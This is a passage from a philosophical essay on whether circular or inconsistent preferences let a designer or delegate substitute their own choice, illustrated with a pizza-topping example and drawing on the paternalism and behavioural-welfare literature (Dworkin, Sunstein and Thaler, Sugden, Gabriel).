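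All four methods rank green peppers below the other toppings, even though they rest on different ideas of what choices are evidence of. So by all four, a designer who says that circular preferences leave nothing to respect is wrong about this diner.

The agreement depends on how firmly the diner rejects green peppers. Suppose the diner chose them over onions when offered only those two, and otherwise chose as before. Green peppers would enter the top cycle. The transitive core would rank only mushrooms above them, while unambiguous choice would still rank both mushrooms and pineapple above them. A delegate would have a weaker case against green peppers, but still no case for serving them when mushrooms are available.

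The diner's choices don't determine which method to use. A delegate who thinks it is always wrong to tell the diner they chose badly has a reason to prefer unambiguous choice. The swaps method suits someone who needs a complete ranking and believes that the diner makes random mistakes. The transitive core is safer for someone who shares that belief but doesn't want to guess. The result also depends on which choices count as evidence. Apesteguia and Ballester note that the transitive core, which gives no ranking from the pairs alone, gives one if the choice from the menu of three also counts. In the pizza case, it then ranks pineapple above onions, the one pair in the cycle that unambiguous choice leaves open.

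People can make these judgements about evidence and respect without caring about pizza. But a designer who compares the methods' results before choosing one can pick the method that gives the answer they wanted. A designer who likes pineapple will find the swaps method persuasive, while one who likes mushrooms can point out that the top cycle allows mushrooms.

The differences may matter less in ordinary data. Bouacida and Martin (2019) applied unambiguous choice and the transitive core to standard laboratory and field data sets. For most individuals, these cautious methods left little doubt about what to select from each menu. Bernheim and Rangel had already proved that unambiguous choice approaches an ordinary consistent ranking as a person's choices come closer to one. The pizza diner is a harder case because the diner's choices form a perfect cycle among three of only four options.

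### Discarding mistakes

The calculations so far treat all the diner's choices as equally good evidence. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to first discard choices that are a poor guide to the person's welfare, then apply their definition to the rest, which they call the welfare-relevant domain.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard a choice on the ground that the person misunderstood what was on offer. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in suspect conditions and is contradicted by the person's choices in better conditions. The error is in how the person understood the options, not in what they chose given that understanding. Evidence of it could include the person's admission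 that they missed something, a simple test of what they knew, or a brain scan that shows damage to the circuits that process what they see.

A diner who took mushrooms for onions in a dim restaurant has made a mistake in this sense, and a good delegate should ignore that choice and ask again in better light. The trouble is that the result depends on which choices the delegate decides to question. Suppose the delegate discards one choice, asks again, and gets a different answer, which also holds when green peppers are on the menu. Unambiguous choice then gives:

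| Discarded choice | New answer | Toppings with nothing above them |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pineapple |
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple | Pineapple |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms | Pineapple and mushrooms |
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions | Pineapple and onions |
| Pineapple from all three | Mushrooms | Mushrooms |

A delegate who loves mushrooms has a motive to discard the diner's choice of pineapple over mushrooms, or of pineapple from all three. They could do this without lying about the diner or even realising it. They may find it odd that anyone would pass over mushrooms, and so check for bad light only on the occasions when the diner did. If the diner sometimes answers the same question differently, repeating only the questions that went against mushrooms will tend to produce more answers in favour of mushrooms.

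Other grounds for discarding choices leave more room for the delegate's own views. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. A diner might plan on Monday to have onions on Tuesday and then ask for pineapple. Some people would trust Monday's choice because it was free of temptation, while others would trust Tuesday's because the diner could then appreciate what each slice was like. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices can't settle which to trust, and their approach keeps both and accepts the ambiguity.

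Asking the diner which choice should count may not settle it either. Bernheim and Rangel treat the answer as one more choice, made under its own conditions, and see no principled reason to give it more weight than the choices it is supposed to judge. Such answers could also form a cycle.

They also consider some simple rules, and the pizza case shows how these can conflict:

- **Trust the simplest choices.** People may think more clearly about two options than about three. But keeping only the pairs restores the cycle, which is the difficulty that the menu of three had removed.
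- **Ignore isolated anomalies.** Among the diner's four choices without green peppers, dropping onions over pineapple is the only single deletion that makes the rest consistent. That favours pineapple. With pairs alone, dropping any one of the three would do.
- **Follow what the person usually does.** This requires a way of counting occasions, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that there are several. A rare occasion may also be the one on which the person understood the options best.

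They do propose a safeguard for cases where an analyst suspects a choice but lacks firm evidence. The analyst can mark the choice as provisionally suspect and show how the conclusions change when it is included or left out. A delegate choosing for the diner would have to disclose that mushrooms ranked first only after the delegate excluded the choice from the menu of three. The diner could then dispute that exclusion, which would be harder if they saw only the pizza.

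However, a designer can't justify putting green peppers first by discarding some of the diner's choices. If the diner never takes green peppers when onions are available, that remains true of any smaller collection of the same choices. Bernheim and Rangel note that, in general, discarding choices can add to the rankings that unambiguous choice settles, but it can't remove an existing one. To put green peppers first, the designer would have to replace the diner's choices with someone else's.

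Bernheim and Rangel do see a role for paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. They suggest filling the gaps with the choices of people whose judgement is sound but who are otherwise similar, for instance in how much they enjoy particular things. So a designer who loves green peppers would be a poor stand-in for a diner who chooses them only when there is nothing else.

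## Whether supplying one's own favourite is paternalism

A diner who gets green peppers because the delegate likes them might well call the delegate paternalistic. Whether the word fits depends on why the delegate chose them and on how paternalism is defined, which philosophers dispute. By some definitions, a delegate can ignore everything the diner wants without being paternalistic.

### Three definitions

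In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that A acts paternalistically towards B when three conditions hold:

- A's act interferes with B's liberty or autonomy.
- A does it without B's consent.
- A does it only because A believes it will improve B's welfare, or otherwise promote B's interests, values or good.

Someone can act without a person's consent even when that person has not refused. If a vegetarian unknowingly eats meat stock in a tomato sauce, the cook has acted without consent, even though the vegetarian never refused the stock.

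Interference is harder to define. Force and lies clearly count, but Dworkin also describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with.

Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes in full, does not require a benevolent motive. She counts A's behaviour towards B as paternalistic if it meets these conditions:

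- It aims to affect B or B's "sphere of legitimate agency".
- It puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's.
- It concerns B's own interests, or other matters that are legitimately B's to control.
- A acts on the belief that A's judgement or agency in these matters is, or probably is, in some respect better than B's.

Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher, defines paternalism as requiring a benevolent motive but not interference. On his definition, A acts paternalistically toward B when A tries to advance B's good in some decision that B faces, because A doubts that B would decide well even with the relevant information. A can do this without restricting B's options.

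Dworkin would rather define paternalism without moral terms if possible, so that people can agree that an act is paternalistic and then argue about whether it is wrong. Shiffrin's definition makes this harder, because one must first decide what is legitimately B's to control. Dworkin also accepts that one definition may suit doctors and patients while another suits laws about unhealthy food.

### Pepperoni and green peppers

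The delegate who serves pepperoni to a vegetarian is trying to do the diner good and believes the diner would choose worse. Shiffrin and Quong would count that as paternalism. Dworkin also requires interference with the diner's autonomy, so for him it matters how the delegate serves the pizza. Hiding the pepperoni under the cheese would interfere, but it is less clear that the delegate interferes by serving it in plain sight when the diner can easily order another pizza.

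Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means that would defeat their own ends, for example by making someone who values safety above convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist will also override ends that seem mistaken. Giving the vegetarian pepperoni is strong paternalism, because the vegetarian has made no error about how to avoid meat. Taking away a slice that the diner doesn't know is poisoned would be weak paternalism.

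The delegate might answer that they paid for the pizza and can give away what they like. Groll tests this defence with two cases. Fatima's doctors have warned her that loud concerts may destroy her hearing, and her friend Rob wants to keep her away from one. In the first case, he hides her car keys. In the second, she would have to take his car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates her property rights only in the first case, but Groll thinks he wrongs her in both. Groll argues that competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation.

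Groll argues that this doesn't make every birthday present an offence, because people who give presents can normally presume that the recipient would welcome them. A delegate who knows that the diner is a vegetarian can't presume that the diner would welcome pepperoni, regardless of who paid for it.

The delegate who serves green peppers simply because they like them is not trying to do the diner good, so neither Dworkin's definition of paternalism nor Quong's applies. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a broader definition, which includes acting with indifference to a person's values or preferences. This delegate is indifferent, but the definition still requires that the act be for the person's own good, so it doesn't apply either.

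Whether supplying one's own favourite is paternalism depends, by Shiffrin's definition, on what the delegate thinks of the diner's judgement. A delegate who orders green peppers out of habit hasn't compared the diner's judgement with their own. But one who thinks, "This diner can't even rank three toppings, so I had better decide," is treating the diner's judgement as inferior. Designers are tempted to disregard inconsistent preferences for the same reason. A designer who relies on this reasoning is paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense, even if they never ask what would be good for the diner.

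If the designer believes that green peppers are better for everyone, they are trying to benefit the diner and think the diner chooses badly. All three definitions then apply, though Dworkin's still requires interference. The pizza is the same whatever the motive, and the designer may not be sure which motive they have, because it is easy to mistake what one likes for what is good. The designer was at least trying to help if they would stop on learning that green peppers make this diner miserable, but not if they would carry on regardless.

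Someone can also impose a choice for moral reasons unrelated to the other person's good. Dworkin's example is a ban on a degrading barroom contest that does not harm its willing participants. A legislature might justify the ban simply by saying that such contests are wrong, and Dworkin does not count this as paternalism. Similarly, a designer who refuses to serve anyone meat because animals suffer may have a good argument, but it is not about what is good for the diner.

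### Value imposition

"Value imposition" fits the green peppers better than "paternalism". Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, uses the term in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) for cases where some people simply impose their values on others. He was concerned with moral doctrines rather than personal tastes. Gabriel argues that even if a company became confident that it had found the true moral theory, it shouldn't build an AI to follow that theory alone. Reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and evidence and argument would not persuade them all. The company would be imposing its judgements on everyone who disagreed, and if the technology were powerful, this could become a form of domination.

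Being right therefore does not excuse imposing a value. The same idea can apply to one person's dinner if value imposition means making someone's outcome depend on values they neither hold nor have accepted. The designer who serves green peppers does this even if they mean well. So does the delegate who puts the vegetarian's enjoyment above their conviction, even if the delegate is right about which pizza the vegetarian would enjoy most.

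Whether supplying one's own favourite is paternalistic depends partly on whether the diner accepts it. Gabriel thinks that the problem largely disappears when people live under principles they have endorsed, even if they endorse them for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because human rights have worked well in practice. A diner can likewise accept another person's taste by ordering the chef's choice.

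*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) draws a related distinction about how willing an AI should be to take risks for its user. The AI could be a proxy that copies the user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developers set or tightly limit. Users have accepted the developers' attitude if they knowingly chose such a tool, but not if they wanted a proxy.

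Gabriel mentions that individuals often have intransitive preferences, but only as an obstacle to combining many people's views into one ranking. He doesn't suggest that this entitles the designer to decide for them.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) distinguishes paternalism, exploitation and domination by whose ends they serve. In paternalism, one person pursues their own idea of another's well-being. In exploitation, they pursue material gain for themselves or a third party. Domination is the general case, in which one person has the power to make another's choices serve the first person's goals, whatever those are. A delegate who serves green peppers because a grower pays a commission is exploiting the diner. One who serves them out of love for green peppers, and has the power to make others eat them, comes closer to plain domination.

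"Domination" is a strong word for serving someone an unwanted topping, and London and Heidari allow for trivial choices. They set two conditions for treating people permissibly, one protecting basic capabilities and the other protecting people's ability to live by their own idea of a good life. Restricting a choice violates these conditions only if the choice matters to those capabilities or that ability. Avoiding meat may be part of how the vegetarian thinks they ought to live, whereas a dislike of green peppers rarely is. The vegetarian therefore has the more serious complaint, even though the delegate who served the pepperoni meant well.

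The table compares the verdicts. In one case, the designer serves mushrooms out of a personal liking for them, which is the same motive as in the ordinary green-pepper case.

| What the designer serves, and why | Paternalism for Dworkin? | For Shiffrin? | For Quong? | Value imposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni, because the vegetarian would enjoy it most | Yes, if it interferes with autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
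| Green peppers, because the designer likes them | No | Only if the designer thinks their own judgement is better | No | Yes |
| Green peppers, because the designer thinks they are better for everyone | Yes, if it interferes with autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mushrooms, because the designer likes them | No | Only if the designer thinks their own judgement is better | No | Yes, unless the diner has accepted the designer's taste |

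### What could be wrong with mushrooms

Mushrooms are part of the diner's preference cycle, so the diner has received something they prefer to at least one alternative. They may have nothing to complain about.

The best argument for supplying one's own favourite is that someone has to bring a slice, and the diner would have swapped any of the three for another. A coin toss would reflect the diner's wishes no better than the delegate's taste does. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggests tossing a coin when two people want different juices and you can bring only one kind, which gives each person a chance of getting their way. Here there is only one diner, so a coin toss would not make the choice fairer. If the delegate gets some pleasure from seeing people eat mushrooms, bringing mushrooms benefits the delegate at nobody's expense.

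One reply is that the diner does lose something, namely the other toppings. London and Heidari's model can make this precise, because it scores a person's options on several qualities without adding up the scores. An option is among the best if no other option is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The scores invented earlier for crunch, savouriness and juiciness were 3, 2, 1 for onions; 2, 1, 3 for pineapple; and 1, 3, 2 for mushrooms. Each topping scores highest on one quality, so all three are among the best.

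London and Heidari's condition about living by one's own idea of a good life requires that, for each of the person's best options, they still have one at least as good on every quality. A diner left with only mushrooms has nothing as crunchy as onions or as juicy as pineapple, so the delegate would have violated the condition if toppings mattered enough for it to apply. A delegate who tossed a coin and brought only mushrooms would have violated it too. The condition is therefore a reason to offer the diner all three slices, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with using one's own taste to pick one.

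The remaining possibilities are that the delegate chose for a bad reason or that the choice wasn't the delegate's to make. Suppose the delegate could easily ask the diner, who is sitting across the table, but tosses a coin instead. The delegate's taste plays no part, yet the diner can fairly object to not being asked. Now suppose the diner says, "Bring me whichever of the three you like best." The delegate's taste is now the whole reason for the choice, and the diner has no complaint. So the delegate wrongs the diner by choosing without authority. The delegate's reason may reveal a careless attitude, but it doesn't wrong the diner by itself.

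Groll's right does not quite cover this, because it concerns people who act for someone else's good. The objection needs a broader right to decide matters within one's own control, whatever the other person's motive. In *Paternalism*, an earlier article with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in John Stuart Mill's case against paternalism. One can support such a right, because it rests on the value of free choice in itself, however good or bad the result. In Mill's view, a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode". The other argument is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it establishes only a presumption against interfering. It has little force here, because each of the three slices loses to another, so the diner's pairwise choices don't show which would do them the most good.

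Sometimes, though, the delegate can't ask, for example because the diner's phone is off and the kitchen is about to close. The diner did ask for a pizza, so the delegate clearly has permission to bring some slice, but has to work out what else the diner would agree to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of hypothetical consent, under which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. People might agree to compulsory seat belts, for example, because they know that they give too little weight to the future. Circular preferences make this kind of consent difficult. The diner wouldn't agree to mushrooms rather than pineapple, and would have a similar objection to each of the other slices. But the diner might still agree to a method of choosing. If they couldn't be reached, most people in the diner's position would probably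 let the delegate pick any of the three, and many wouldn't care whether the delegate used a coin or the delegate's own taste.

Gabriel discusses a version of this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. If people chose principles for AI without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, nobody could tailor the principles to suit themselves. Gabriel suggests, somewhat tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control, partly because they would value their own freedom. In the pizza case, that means asking the diner when possible. These people might still let a delegate settle a harmless tie by taste, since each of them could turn out to be the delegate. They would have more reason to object if one designer settled ties for a million people, because that designer's taste would push every tie the same way. They would also worry about a designer who could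 decide what counted as a tie.

Hypothetical consent can't replace asking, because the delegate only imagines that the diner has agreed. The diner can also give real consent in advance. London and Heidari describe someone who installs software before a night out so that they can't send messages while drunk. A diner who knows that their preferences form a cycle could similarly say, "If I can't decide, get whatever is quickest."

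If the tie is real, little is at stake and the diner can't be reached, a delegate who brings mushrooms is hard to fault. The claim that nothing is wrong holds in that case and when the diner has handed over the choice, but not when the delegate could have asked.

### Whether a cycle makes a choice involuntary

A designer could still deny that the diner has any authority to respect. Perhaps only competent people who choose voluntarily have it, and someone whose preferences are circular isn't really choosing.

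The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made voluntary choice central to the debate. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes his rule that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. This is soft paternalism, whereas hard paternalism overrides voluntary choices. In an example of Mill's, someone who doesn't understand your language is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold them back until it was clear whether they knew about the danger. If they did, the soft paternalist would let them go, but a hard paternalist might still stop them.

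Feinberg's rule is about state coercion. According to Arneson's later article, *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and he took no position on paternalistic reasons in private conduct. Applying his distinction to a delegate therefore goes beyond his theory, but Groll applies it to friends and parents in much the same way.

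Serving the vegetarian pepperoni is hard paternalism, because they refuse meat knowingly and voluntarily. Overriding a choice within the cycle is a less clear case, because the diner may not know that their preferences are circular, and ignorance of an important fact can make a choice less than fully voluntary. None of the students in Tversky's applicant experiment knew that theirs were circular. If the diner is about to pay a penny for a swap that will lead back to the slice they started with, a friend could reasonably stop them and explain the cycle. Soft paternalism permits no more than that, so once the diner understands, the friend must respect their choice, even if the diner still wants to swap.

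A cycle by itself also doesn't show that the diner is incapable of choosing. It is a pattern across three choices, none of which is clearly the faulty one. Suppose the diner freely took onions over pineapple, and then pineapple over mushrooms, knowing what each was like. If they had stopped there, nobody would have questioned either choice. Taking mushrooms over onions an hour later can't make the earlier choices involuntary.

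Capable people also produce cycles, as Tversky's Harvard students did. Groll describes competence as a threshold for the decision at hand, so a person may be competent to make one decision and not another. If the diner couldn't tell the pizzas apart, or forgot the question before answering it, that would be better evidence that they weren't competent to choose a topping. A cycle might prompt a delegate to check for such problems, but the delegate can't infer them from the cycle alone.

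Even if the delegate found such a problem, they would still need a reason that concerned the diner. London and Heidari illustrate justified paternalism with two friends on a subway platform. One is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a train going the wrong way, and his friend pulls him off. She knows where he wants to go, he doesn't realise he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than the journey would. Snatching a poisoned slice from the diner's hand could meet all these conditions.

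A delegate who picks a slice from the diner's preference cycle can't claim to know that the diner wants it, because the diner may have no settled preference among those slices. But the delegate does know that the diner wants something other than green peppers. If the diner really couldn't choose, the delegate would have to choose for the diner's sake, and the delegate's own fondness for green peppers wouldn't help with that.

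## The argument that inconsistency leaves the choice to the designer

A designer can accept that the diner is perfectly competent and still claim the choice of topping. The claim is only that the diner's preferences have run out, and that once they have, nobody can complain about what fills the gap. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. The diner's preferences do not rank the options.
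2. Respect for preferences gives guidance only where there is a ranking.
3. Someone has to choose, and every way of choosing comes from the designer.
4. So the designer's own favourite wrongs the diner no more than any other choice would.

This designer would say that tossing a coin, measuring the diner's pleasure or asking a panel of chefs would also be the designer's choice of method, so they may as well serve the food they themselves prefer. They don't claim to know what is good for the diner.

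### A gap with edges

The diner's preferences don't rank onions, pineapple and mushrooms against one another, but all four methods compared earlier rank green peppers below them. The argument therefore can't justify serving green peppers, though it might still justify serving mushrooms.

A designer could object that the pizza example is too tidy and that real preferences are much less consistent. There is good evidence for this. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a study that asked people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death or injury on the road. The researchers randomly gave people a starting figure of £25 or £75, then moved it up and down to find the least and the most that each would pay. To cut the annual risk of death by 4 in 100,000, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while those who started at £75 would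 pay at least £232. The ranges didn't overlap, although the researchers knew that the starting figure could influence people's answers and had hoped that the effect would be small.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, and Thaler, an economist, conclude that in many areas people lack "clear, stable, or well-ordered preferences". They make more of this than most writers do, but they still think people's preferences rule out some options. How much employees save for retirement depends heavily on how their employer presents the choice, yet most people wouldn't want to save 99 per cent of their income, and Sunstein and Thaler doubt that any presentation would persuade them to. A designer who wants to impose their own favourite option therefore has to show that the person's preferences don't rule it out.

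### Respect without a ranking

Ordinary economics supports the idea that only a ranking can guide us. Sugden (2006) explains that economists conventionally judge how a policy affects each person by that person's own preferences, usually provided these are coherent and reflect the person's considered judgement. Sugden thinks people often have no such preferences. If preferences matter only because they measure what is good for someone, it is hard to see why anyone should defer to circular preferences, which fail to measure it.

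However, people can have a claim to make a decision even when they can't rank the outcomes. A voter who can't rank three candidates may leave the ballot blank, vote on a whim or follow a friend's advice, but the official who counts the ballots may not choose for them. Likewise, the diner's authority over their own dinner, which the last section defended, doesn't depend on being able to rank the toppings.

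Thoma (2020) describes an ideal, shared by many economists, that they should avoid imposing their own or anyone else's idea of what is good for a person. They should override her views about what she wants to do, or have done to her, only to serve other people's interests. A person can have such views without ranking the outcomes. Sunstein and Thaler themselves point out that many employees would rather not choose a pension plan at all. An employee can firmly hold this preference about how the decision is made even if her preferences among the plans are inconsistent.

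Preferences about method could also form a cycle. A diner might prefer being asked over a coin toss, a coin toss over a friend's choice, and a friend's choice over being asked. The designer could then make the same argument about the choice of method. But that argument would need its own evidence, because circular choices among toppings don't show that the diner also has circular preferences about how to choose them.

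### The cafeteria and the claim that paternalism is inevitable

The designer is on firmer ground in saying that someone has to choose. Sunstein and Thaler make the point with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put the food in some order, and they list four strategies:

- Put first what she thinks would make the customers best off, all things considered.
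- Choose the order at random.
- Put first what she thinks would make the customers as obese as possible.
- Give the customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

Opponents of paternalism would want the cafeteria director to arrange the food so that customers get what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is often impossible, because what customers would choose depends on the arrangement. They doubt that anyone would recommend a random order or a fattening one. They argue that the director must then rely on her own judgement of what is good for the customers, which makes a form of paternalism unavoidable. In this respect they call the anti-paternalist position "incoherent".

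The real cases involve more consequential choices than dessert, such as retirement saving. One study found that when employees had to opt out of a retirement plan instead of opting in, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. A majority of employees kept the plan's standard contribution of 3 per cent of pay, although fewer than 1 per cent of those hired before the change had chosen it.

An employer could avoid setting a default by requiring everyone to choose. Sunstein and Thaler answer that the employer still picks this arrangement, and that it is partly paternalistic because it forces a decision on people who would rather avoid one. It also affected enrolment, which was higher than when employees had to opt in but lower than when they had to opt out. Sunstein and Thaler are right that no arrangement is neutral, but an employer who requires a choice still lets employees decide whether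 to enrol. The designer always picks the method of choosing, but that decides the outcome only if the method leaves the person no say.

The word "paternalism" is also a problem. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. A director who arranges the food by drawing lots affects what people eat but isn't trying to improve their lives, so by this definition she isn't paternalistic. Sunstein and Thaler partly concede this when they call the alternatives to paternalism "unattractive" rather than nonexistent. They show that influencing people's choices is inevitable, and they recommend doing it paternalistically.

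### Why unavoidable influence is not all equal

Even if the designer will influence the result whatever they do, it doesn't follow that their own favourite is as good as any other choice. In the cafeteria example, all four strategies affect what the customers eat, yet Sunstein and Thaler expect every reader to see that trying to make people obese is worse than trying to make them healthy.

The list leaves out a fifth director, who puts her own favourite dishes first because she likes them. She is the designer in the four-step argument, and Sunstein and Thaler don't support her, since they defend steering people only because it will benefit those people. They also want customers and employees to be free to reject the planner's preferred option, partly to protect them from planners who are confused or have bad motives.

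Influence also comes in different amounts, which their evidence makes it possible to estimate. New Jersey once gave drivers a cheaper car insurance policy with no right to sue unless they paid for that right, and about 20 per cent bought it. In Pennsylvania the standard policy included the right to sue, and 75 per cent kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states want different things. If they are correct, and if nobody simply goes against whatever the standard policy is, the drivers fall into three groups:

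| Drivers | Share |
|---|---|
| Would have the right to sue under either standard policy | 20% |
| Would go without it under either | 25% |
| Would end up with whatever the legislators made standard | 55% |

A legislator who chose the default policy according to personal taste would have decided the matter for 55 per cent of drivers, while one who made the same policy compulsory would have decided it for all of them. The 45 per cent who would get what they wanted under either default have good reason to object to compulsion, and the legislator couldn't justify it to them by saying that some influence on their choice was unavoidable.

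The same comparison applies to the diner. If the designer serves mushrooms because they love mushrooms, a change in the designer's taste would change the meal, but it wouldn't if the designer tossed a fair coin or asked the diner. The designer chooses the method in every case but chooses the topping only in the first. So it doesn't follow that all the methods are equal, though the harm may be slight, as it is when the delegate can't reach the diner.

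### Better off by whose judgement?

Sunstein and Thaler's planner is supposed to help people by their own standards. In the 2003 article, they describe people's mistakes as decisions those people would change with complete information, unlimited mental abilities and perfect willpower. In their book *Nudge* (2008), they say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

A planner can sometimes check directly which option people prefer. In a study by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees brought in statements of their retirement investments. The researchers showed each of them the range of incomes that three unlabelled portfolios would probably produce. One was the employee's own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. An employer who moved people towards the median portfolio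 could justify this by the employees' own judgement, without relying on the employer's taste in investments.

A person's own judgment is a much harder standard to apply when it changes with the situation. Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, gives the example of people who value a thing more when they own it. There is usually no correct answer to how much the thing is worth to them, so he doubts that "as judged by themselves" has a clear meaning in such cases. Designers often respond by dividing the person into a far-sighted Planner and an impulsive Doer, and siding with the Planner. Sugden objects that showing a choice to be impulsive does not show that careful thought would reveal the person's true values.

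The pizza diner is a pure case of this difficulty, because a planner who wants to follow the diner's own judgement has to choose among three conflicting ones. Sunstein and Thaler's standard clearly rules out green peppers, but among the options in the cycle it does little to stop a well-meaning designer from unknowingly following their own taste.

### Sugden's reply

Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, responds to an argument very close to the designer's. The argument is that if a person's preferences conflict, someone needs a basis for deciding between them and will have to override some, so paternalism is inevitable. Sugden answers that markets work by mutual advantage, a principle that isn't paternalistic and doesn't require coherent preferences. A shopkeeper can sell a customer onion pizza today and mushroom pizza tomorrow, with both people benefiting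 each time, without forming a view about which the customer really prefers.

Sugden's disagreement with Sunstein and Thaler is partly about whom economists should advise. Sunstein and Thaler write for planners, whom they later renamed "choice architects". A planner who has to give people something needs to know which of their conflicting preferences to count. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that economists should instead address each citizen and show them that an institution or policy is in their interests. A diner can value a food market for the chance to get whatever they want and are willing to pay for, when they want it, without anyone deciding which of their conflicting preferences about toppings counts.

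The 2018 article begins with a story to illustrate this. On a Friday, Sugden hears that Saturday will be sunny and plans to clean the patio and weed the flower beds. On Saturday morning he feels the warmth, changes his mind and goes to the beach. He arrives late at a crowded café and worries that the crab sandwiches have run out, but the owner has plenty. She also saw the forecast on Friday, expected people to come on impulse, and bought extra crab.

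The owner knew better than her customers what they would want. Sugden admits there is some case for calling her paternalistic by Sunstein and Thaler's definition, or by a similar one from the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand and Bill New. He thinks she isn't, because she has no interest in whether people stick to their plans or ought to want crab. She aims to be ready to trade whenever they are willing to, on terms that also suit her.

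Having to make a decision that affects someone else is different from basing it on one's own preferences, but the designer's argument treats them as the same. In the story, the owner made a decision on Friday that affected what Sugden ate on Saturday, and nobody else could have made it for her. But she based it on what she expected customers to want, so she might have bought crab even if she disliked it. If she had stocked only green-pepper sandwiches because she loved them, the customers could have walked out and left her with a lot of unsold sandwiches. A delegate who brings the diner green peppers doesn't face that risk.

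### How inconsistent people gain from trade

Sugden backs up the story with a model that he developed with Ben McQuillin. Many identical consumers each start with one unit of wine and one unit of "money", which stands for everything else they might consume, and they have two periods in which to use it all up. In the first period, they care mostly about money and expect this to continue. In the second, they care mostly about wine. In the first period, they try to maximise

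u₁ = 0.5(0.75 ln m₁ + 0.25 ln w₁) + 0.5(0.75 ln m₂ + 0.25 ln w₂),

where m and w are the amounts of money and wine they consume in each period. In the second period, they maximise u₂ = 0.25 ln m₂ + 0.75 ln w₂ instead. The weights have swapped.

If the consumers can trade only with one another, nobody gains. They all want to sell wine in the first period and buy it in the second, so its price is 1/3 at first and 3 later, and everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period. If traders who don't want wine but can predict prices join the market, they buy wine when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, until competition among them brings the price to 1 in both periods and their profits to zero.

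| | Money, period 1 | Wine, period 1 | Money, period 2 | Wine, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With traders | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each consumer sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys it back in the second. As Sugden puts it, the traders have in effect arranged an exchange between a person and the same person later on. Both sides of the exchange are voluntary, and the traders don't have to decide which set of preferences is the real one.

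In his model, consumers are better off with the traders when judged by their second-period preferences (u₂ is −0.56 instead of −0.69). But if we put what they actually consume into the first-period formula, they are worse off (u₁ is −0.84 instead of −0.69), because they drink far more wine later than they had planned. If they had foreseen this in the first period, they would have voted to keep the traders out.

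Sugden answers that a person over time is made up of successive selves, each responsible for its own decisions, and that the "continuing person" identifies with all of them. On this view, the first self has no authority over what the second self drinks. Some people do think of themselves this way, but others regard their considered plans as what they really want and their later impulses as lapses. They could reject Sugden's standard, so he still has to take a view about which preferences count. His view does have the merit of not depending on his own preferences about wine.

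### Objections to mutual advantage

Le Grand's objection begins with goods that people can't trade. *Future Imperfect* (Le Grand, 2018) adapts one of Sugden's examples, in which a young woman called Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine that she doesn't much want. Her father expects her to value it later. For her own good, he could stop her from selling it, or he could buy it from her cheaply, store it, and sell it back at a higher price when her tastes have changed. Buying it and selling it back fits the principle of mutual advantage because both sales are voluntary.

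Jane can't trade her health this way, selling the surplus at 18 and buying it back at 65. The government could imitate the trade by paying her to avoid unhealthy habits now and taxing her later. Le Grand thinks this would still be paternalism, because the government would be replacing Jane's present judgement with its own for the sake of her future good. The only way he sees to avoid this is to treat the younger and older Janes as separate people, with the government bargaining on behalf of the absent older one. Followers of Sugden who reject this can't support the policy.

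Le Grand also denies that paternalists must favour one set of preferences arbitrarily. When Jane wants to buy cigarettes, the government might doubt her judgement for several reasons:

- **She may not know how large the risk is.** The government should then inform her and let her decide.
- **She may care less about the future than officials think she should.** Apart from any uncertainty about the future, this is simply her preference, and Le Grand sees no basis for calling it wrong.
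- **She may be unable to imagine life at 65 with a serious illness.** This is a failure of reasoning, and Le Grand thinks it can justify stepping in.

The government would then be helping Jane towards an end of her own, which Le Grand supposes to be as much well-being as possible over her lifetime. It wouldn't always side with her older self. If giving up smoking would reduce her well-being at 18 by more than it would increase it at 65, the government should leave her alone.

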